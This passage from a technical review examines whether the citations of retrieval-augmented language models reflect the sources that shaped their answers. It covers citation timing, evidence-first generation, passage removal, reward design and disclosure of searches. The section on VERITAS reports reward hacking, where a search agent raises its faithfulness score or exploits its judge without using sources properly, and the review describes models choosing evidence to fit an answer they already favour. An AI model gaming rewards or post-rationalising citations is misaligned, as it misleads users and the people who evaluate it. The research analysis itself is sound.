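The study is known for the finding that even random citations make people trust an answer more, but this regression gives it only weak support. The table has no standard error for the 0.13. If the groups were of similar size, the standard error would be about 0.09, and the data would be compatible with no effect. There is stronger evidence that people trusted random citations less than relevant ones, and that citations in general had some effect, although 0.39 is small compared with a baseline of 8.25.

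People trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. This seems to conflict with Search Arena, where users tended to prefer answers with more citations. The task may explain the difference, since Search Arena's users compared two answers side by side, which makes a longer list of sources easy to notice. Parrish and colleagues found a similar pattern when judges compared two answers. Each additional excerpt made judges 2.8 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it accompanied, or 4.2 points if they also saw the arguments. A system ranked by users' votes could therefore rank higher by adding quotes, whether or not they add evidence.

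Checking citations seems to reduce trust. According to *When Retrieval Makes an Answer Sound Safer Than It Is*, which summarises the citation experiment, participants who opened and examined the citations reported less trust than others. If participants chose whether to check, however, their existing doubts could have led them to do so. To test whether checking itself reduces trust, researchers would have to randomly assign some participants to open the sources.

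A random citation is also the easiest kind to catch, because the page is usually about something else. A reader who quickly checks a source quoted out of context would find the quoted words on a page about the right subject, and might come away more confident. *Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models* (2024) presents a method for making citations more accurate, and its ethics statement includes a warning that even correct citations can create a false sense of trust in this way.

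## Constraints on how answers and citations are produced

A debate challenges an answer after a system has written it. Developers can also constrain how the system produces the answer, for example by making it choose its evidence before it writes or by withholding any sentence whose citation fails a check. Such a constraint often addresses only one of the three faults.

### When the system adds its citations

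The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) classifies systems by when they find their evidence. Of the methods that use external text, 58% retrieve it before writing the answer, 18% retrieve it afterwards, 4% retrieve it while writing, and 20% receive it with the task. Retrieving text early doesn't determine when the model chooses its citations, because a model with five passages in its input can still write a sentence and then look for a passage to cite.

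A system that writes from memory and then searches for sources post-rationalises by design, but it can still score well. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia et al., 2025) compares citing during writing with citing afterwards, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for nearly all methods. It measures correctness by combining precision and recall against each dataset's reference citations.

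| Dataset | Correctness, citing during writing | Correctness, citing afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| ALCE (open questions) | 21% | 42% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 12% | 12% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 27% | 26% |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 94% | 75% |

Two library staff also judged samples of the answers, and found every claim supported in 78% of those with citations added afterwards and 69% of those with citations added during writing. Saxena and colleagues recommend citing afterwards for high-stakes uses, mainly because it covers more of the reference sources. But they define coverage in almost the same way as recall, and the two can't be the same quantity. On FEVER, citing during writing had a coverage of 27%, and a recall of 27% would limit correctness to 43%, which is lower than the correctness they reported. The two methods also differed in more than timing, and none of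 the measures tested whether a source had influenced the answer.

Larger models seem to cite better while writing an answer than when citations are added afterwards. In *Attribute or Abstain*, Buchmann, Liu and Gurevych (2024) gave models whole documents averaging 1,300 to 8,500 words, depending on the dataset. GPT-4 scored 60 out of 100 for evidence quality when it cited as it wrote, and 47 when a search program found the evidence afterwards. Its answer quality hardly changed. Two small models did much better with the search program, and Longchat's evidence score rose from 11 to 41. *C²-Cite* (2026) notes that citing during writing needs only one pass but relies on the model following the citation format. Small models may fail at following that format.

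Newer models still leave out sources when an answer needs several. In *Citation Failure in LLMs*, Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) give the example of a question about a coup in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document names Kinshasa as the capital and another dates a coup there, so a reader needs both to check the answer. Buchmann and Gurevych tested 18 models and scored citations only where the answer was right. GPT-5.2 always cited the required document when one was enough, but it cited only 87.0% of the required documents on MuSiQue, a set of questions that need several. A search program given the question and the correct answer found 70.4% of those documents.

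### Choosing evidence before writing

Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, reversed the usual order. Their system works in three steps:

1. The model copies out the spans of the source documents that it will use, which can be shorter than a sentence.
2. It groups the spans, with one group for each sentence of the answer, and puts the groups in order.
3. It writes each sentence from its group of spans and the sentences already written.

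The spans then serve as the citations. The researchers also tried a version that combines the last two steps, and human judges compared it with a method that cites whole documents. Both methods used Google's Gemini.

| Task and method | Sentences fully supported | Time to check an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, spans chosen first | 94.4% | 35 seconds |
| Questions, whole documents cited | 87.6% | 59 seconds |
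| Summaries, spans chosen first | 79.9% | 22 seconds |
| Summaries, whole documents cited | 89.3% | 47 seconds |

Choosing spans first saved readers time on both tasks but improved support only for questions. It also takes more computing time because the model has to run several times. Of 109 sentences the judges marked as unsupported, about 42% had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same sentence as the chosen span or the one next to it. The model could still read the text around its spans and used some of that text.

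It could not read all of that text, however, because the program shortened the input by cutting each document off after its last chosen span. If the model chooses "Norvane raises wheat yields by a tenth" from the invented fertiliser review, for example, it writes its answer with the line before, which attributes the claim to the manufacturer, but without the line after, which rejects it. The model had the whole review when it chose the span, so it could have avoided the mistake then, but the later steps can't correct it. The judges might not notice the mistake either, because they assessed only whether the cited spans, taken in isolation, supported each sentence.

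In *VeriCite* (2025), the model drafts an answer with citations, checks each passage separately for information that helps answer the question, and then writes a final version. The model can drop a bad citation from the draft, but it can't recover a sentence missing from a passage by checking that passage alone.

### Why the written order proves little

GopherCite's formula, given earlier, has the answer first and the evidence second. A system that chooses its evidence first follows the opposite formula:

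P(answer, evidence | question, documents) = P(evidence | question, documents) × P(answer | evidence, question, documents)

Both formulas are always true, because probability theory allows anyone to split a joint probability in either order. They describe the order of writing, and the order of causes can differ from it. If the model is already leaning towards an answer *a*, its choice of evidence may depend on that answer:

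P(evidence | question, documents) = Σ P(*a* | question, documents) × P(evidence | *a*, question, documents)

where the sum runs over the answers the model might be leaning towards. For example, a model that knows the capital of Germany can pick out a sentence because it mentions Berlin, quote it, and then write "Berlin". The evidence appears first on the page, but the model chose it to fit the answer.

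Elbakian and Carton (2025), in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, tested whether models' accuracy changes when they answer before quoting evidence rather than after. They gave GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 a document and asked for a label, such as whether the document supports a scientific claim, along with quotes to justify it. They used 300 items from each of five datasets. GPT-4 was 3.6 to 5.2 percentage points more accurate on four datasets when it gave the label first, and 1.8 points less accurate on the fifth. The order made no significant difference for Gemini. Elbakian and Carton write in their introduction that order does not matter, but in their results section they report significant differences for GPT-4 on three datasets.

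Quoting first therefore brought no general gain in accuracy. This result doesn't show whether the quotes influenced the labels, and Elbakian and Carton don't claim that they did. They describe such quotes as text that a model produces alongside its answer and that may not reveal how it reached that answer. Many current models also reason at length before the visible answer begins, so they may have settled on an answer before they write any quotes.

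A system that runs the model once to choose a passage and again to write the answer allows a better test. After the model has chosen its passage, a program could change the relevant fact in it before the writing step. If the answer stays the same, the passage did not determine it. Slobodkin and colleagues measured support, quality and checking time, but not whether changing the passage changed the answer.

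### Removing passages to see whether the answer changes

ContextCite (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) is a method for finding the parts of the input that caused a model to write a statement, whether or not they support it. It removes random sets of sentences from the input and measures how likely the model is to write the same statement from what remains.

In an invented example, a model's input contains three sentences: the result of the favourable Norvane trial, the manufacturer's claim, and a remark about the weather. The model answers that Norvane raises yields. Removing the remark about the weather makes no difference, so the table leaves it out. The last column gives the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which suit this calculation better than probabilities because they have no upper or lower limit.

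| Trial result | Manufacturer's claim | Probability of the same answer | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 95% | 2.9 |
| Kept | Removed | 88% | 2.0 |
| Removed | Kept | 27% | −1.0 |
| Removed | Removed | 12% | −2.0 |

ContextCite fits a simple sum to these numbers:

log-odds ≈ −2 + 4 × (trial kept) + 1 × (claim kept)

where each bracket is 1 if the sentence is kept and 0 if it isn't. The trial therefore gets a score of 4, the manufacturer's claim gets 1 and the weather gets 0. The answer came mostly from the trial.

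A program could try all eight combinations of three sentences, but with 98 sentences, as in one of the paper's examples, it has to take a sample. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used only 32 combinations for that example, which works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. Their fitting method, LASSO, uses this by pushing small scores to zero. They tested ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, and it identified influential sentences at least as well as simpler methods based on similarity of meaning or on the model's attention. But 32 combinations require 32 extra runs of the model, and the method needs the probability of the original answer, which a commercial product may not reveal.

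Random removal also handles duplicates better than removing one sentence at a time. Suppose two passages each state the answer, and the model gives that answer 95% of the time when at least one passage is present and 5% of the time when neither is. Removing either passage alone changes nothing, so both would seem irrelevant. A linear fit to all four combinations of keeping or removing the passages gives each a score of 2.9. The linear sum is a rough description because the second copy adds nothing once the first is present, but the scores still show that the passages matter.

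Knowledge from training is harder to deal with, because a program can't remove it by editing the input. If the model gives the same answer 94% of the time with no passages, every score will be close to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues treat that as the right result when a model answers from memory, but a score near zero shows only that the answer didn't need the passage. The model may have read the answer there in the original run and relied on memory only when the passage was missing. For facts the model knows, changing the passage is more informative than removing it. In the earlier experiment with altered numbers, a Qwen model usually followed the altered passages even when it could recall the original number.

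At a minimum, testers need to know how well a model does without any evidence. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) compares that baseline with how well the model does when given only the right evidence and when given everything the system retrieved. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly from memory, 90% with the right evidence and 75% with the retrieved text, the retrieved text provides half of the possible gain. The share of correct answers with good citations wouldn't show this, because some of those answers would have been correct anyway.

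A citation can pass all these tests and still mislead. Suppose the review's sentence about Norvane, retrieved without the rest of its paragraph, caused the answer. Citing that sentence is faithful, and removing it will change the answer.

ContextCite could even hide the problem when the model has the full review. Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose giving a model only the highest-scoring sentences, to check an answer or write it again. Both uses improved Llama-3-8B's results on two sets of factual questions. In the Norvane case, however, the manufacturer's claim would score highly, and the sentence rejecting it would get a negative score because it makes the answer less likely. Keeping only the top sentences would therefore leave out the correction. Also showing readers the sentences with the most negative scores might alert them to counter-evidence, provided the system had retrieved it.

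### Rewarding faithful reasoning

Search agents that earn rewards only for correct answers have little reason to use their sources properly. VERITAS, a training method by Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, adds rewards for how the agent reasons. It starts from the method behind Search-R1, one of the agents in the planting study, and uses this reward:

reward = correct answer + 0.05 × (reasoning uses the retrieved text) + 0.02 × (answer appears in the reasoning)

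The researchers also measured whether each search followed from the reasoning before it, but didn't reward this because the agents already did it well. The table gives averages over seven question sets. The VERITAS rows show a version with only the reward for using retrieved text.

| Training | Correct answers | Reasoning uses retrieved text | Answer appears in final reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
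| Search-R1 | 43.1% | 60.8% | 80.8% |
| Search-R1 with a reward for correct format | 43.6% | 36.3% | 15.0% |
| VERITAS, extra reward phased in | 44.7% | 69.7% | 86.9% |
| VERITAS, extra reward from the start | 43.3% | 76.6% | Not reported |

The paper's headline gains, for the version with both extra rewards, are relative increases of about 14% and 7.7%, or 8.5 and 6.2 percentage points. Accuracy rose by less than two points, though three repeated training runs gave similar results.

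The format reward had side effects that accuracy didn't reveal. With it, the agent often started a new search without discussing what it had just retrieved, and it tended to keep searching until it ran out of searches and had to answer. Its accuracy was slightly higher than before, although its written reasoning had become a poor guide to its answers.

Zhou and colleagues say that using the faithfulness reward early leads to reward hacking, in which the agent raises its score without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. To avoid this, they phased the reward in after the first pass through the training data. The published averages are weak evidence of hacking. Starting early gave the highest faithfulness score and about the same accuracy as Search-R1, which might just be a worse trade-off than the phased version. One would have to read the agent's reasoning to judge whether the higher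 score reflected better use of the text.

Another weakness is the judge, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on labels from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which agreed with one of the researchers on 91 of 100 examples. The same judge provided the reward during training and the scores afterwards. An agent that learned to exploit the judge's mistakes would raise both its reward and its scores, so part of the gain may not be real. Each training run also occupies dozens of high-end graphics processors for several days.

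VERITAS does not reward citations. Its judge compares the reasoning with the retrieved text, not with the full document, so an agent that reasoned carefully from the review's misleading sentence would earn the full reward.

Khan and Bhuyan propose an untested penalty that would target citations directly by applying the planting test during training. The penalty needs no judge model, so the agent has no judge to deceive. The agent might still learn to recognise planted fragments, for instance by ignoring incomplete sentences at the end of a passage, without getting better at citing what it used. Varying the fragments' position and wording would make this harder.

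### Checking the passage in its whole document

The most direct way to catch a source taken out of context is to give a checker the claim, the passage and the full document, and ask whether the passage still supports the claim. Adding a short header to each passage during indexing takes less computation, but the checker then has only the context included in the header.

Elbakian and Carton ran a test that comes close to this. They gave models the passages that people had marked as evidence, either alone or with the full document, and compared the accuracy of the labels.

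| Dataset | GPT-4, passages only | GPT-4, with document | Gemini 1.5, passages only | Gemini 1.5, with document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 82.7% | 88.7% | 79.7% | 88.5% |
| Scientific claims | 90.7% | 94.7% | 89.0% | 94.7% |
| Health claims | 85.0% | 94.7% | 86.3% | 85.7% |
| Clinical trials | 92.0% | 90.7% | 89.3% | 88.0% |
| Personal attacks | 91.7% | 81.3% | 90.1% | 83.2% |

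The document helped with reading comprehension and scientific claims, and it helped GPT-4 with health claims. It made both models worse at spotting personal attacks, where one hostile phrase can be enough to identify an attack and the rest of the comment is a distraction. Pointing out the evidence also helped. On scientific claims, GPT-4 scored only 84.3% when it had to find the relevant part of the document itself.

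People had carefully selected these passages as good evidence, so the test doesn't show whether having the full document protects a model from a misleading passage. In the earlier experiments with misrepresented medical studies, which are closer to that situation, the full study did not reliably help. A whole document lets a checker notice the missing context, but the checker still has to understand it.

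An obvious objection to checking citations against full documents is that the checker must process much more text. Ten passages of 100 tokens each total about 1,000 tokens, while ten documents of 6,000 tokens each total 60,000. A developer could reserve the full check for the claims that matter most, such as drug doses, or have the checker read only the paragraphs next to each cited passage. Reading only those paragraphs would catch the rejected claim about Norvane but miss an exception twenty pages later in a contract.

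### Declining to answer when support fails

A system can also withhold a statement when the check fails. This is less useful the more often the checker is wrong. Buchmann and colleagues compared three automatic checkers with human judgments of about 200 statements from each of three datasets. The best checker was right 79–83% of the time, and the lowest result was 68%. Buchmann and Gurevych cite research in which accuracy fell to about 50% in complex cases.

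Suppose a checker is right 80% of the time, for both supported and unsupported statements, and a system writes 100 statements, of which 25 are unsupported. The checker removes 20 of the unsupported statements and 15 of the 75 supported ones. This cuts the unsupported share from 25% to about 8% (5 of the remaining 65), but the user loses a fifth of the supported statements. Withholding the whole answer whenever one statement fails would be much worse. If the checker's errors are independent, an answer with five supported statements would be shown only 33% of the time.

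A failed citation also doesn't mean the answer is wrong. In the comparison where GPT-5.2's citations were incomplete, all the answers were correct. Buchmann and colleagues found that the quality of the evidence helped predict the quality of the answer when the answer was a single fact, but not when it combined several, because models had difficulty giving evidence for complex claims. A rule that deletes every statement whose citation fails would therefore remove many good answers to difficult questions. A system could instead keep such statements and mark them as unverified.

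Models can also decline to answer because the sources don't contain an answer. On questions about scientific papers, GPT-4 scored 71 out of 100 at recognising unanswerable questions when it cited from the whole paper, and 56 when a search program had selected a few paragraphs for it. On Wikipedia questions, it scored higher with selected paragraphs, at 61 compared with 57.

Some systems answer even when the retrieved evidence is inadequate. In *Return or Revise?* (2026), a model drafts an answer and then decides from retrieved evidence whether to replace it. The instructions tell it to keep the draft if the evidence is insufficient, irrelevant or conflicting. Even the baseline prompt forbids the answer "unknown". Always answering makes sense in a test that scores only correct answers, because a wrong answer scores no worse than "unknown". In a product with citations, users would need to know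 when the system had kept an answer despite conflicting evidence.

Declining to answer doesn't help with out-of-context sources if the checker sees only the passage. The checker's errors on these sources are systematic, so running it again or raising the threshold won't remove them.

### Disclosing what the search found

To judge a one-sided selection, a reader needs to know what the system searched for and what it left out. A useful record would list the queries, the number of passages examined and any passages that opposed the answer.

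The number of passages can reverse the meaning of a citation. The earlier calculation assumed that 1 in 100 passages seems to support a true claim and 1 in 1,000 seems to support a false one. Suppose a system reports that it examined *n* passages and found exactly one that supports its claim. This result is

10 × (0.99 / 0.999)^(n − 1)

times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. For 100 passages, the ratio is about 4, which favours the claim. At about 255 passages it falls to 1. For 1,000 passages, the result is about 840 times more likely if the claim is false, because a true claim should have had around ten supporting passages. Without the number, the reader would see the same citation in every case. The exact figures depend on invented rates and on independent passages, so a real system couldn't print such a ratio beside its answer. But a reader who knows that only one of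 1,000 passages agreed has good reason to be suspicious.

The queries can be just as revealing. In the experiment with fictional authors, most of GPT-5.6 Luna's queries repeated the user's wrong suggestion, and anyone who saw them could have noticed this. The program that runs the searches should record the queries, because a model's own account of them could be incomplete or wrong.

A record of opposing passages is useful only if the search finds some. After the wrong suggestion, Luna usually retrieved no counter-evidence, so an accurate record would have been empty. Disclosure therefore works best with an instruction to look for opposing evidence or a program that searches for it automatically. The model could still choose weak objections and leave out strong ones. Listing every opposing passage would prevent this, but the list might be too long to read.

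### Which fault each constraint addresses

In this table, "tested" means an experiment measured the effect named in the cell, and "argued" means the case for the effect rests on reasoning. A dash means the constraint doesn't directly address the fault.

| Constraint | Decontextualised source | One-sided selection | Post-rationalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose evidence before writing | Argued: short spans could make it worse | — | Argued: tests measured support, not influence |
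| Remove passages and compare answers | — | Argued: negative scores could reveal opposing text | Tested on small models; unclear when the model knows the answer |
| Alter facts and compare answers | — | — | Tested on small models |
| Reward faithful reasoning | — | — | Tested for reasoning, not for citations |
| Penalise citations that follow planted words | — | — | Argued |
| Check the whole document | Tested, with mixed results | — | — |
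| Decline when a check fails | Argued: works only if the checker sees the context | — | — |
| Disclose queries, counts and opposing passages | — | Argued | — |
| Instruct the agent to seek opposing evidence | — | Tested, with mixed results | — |
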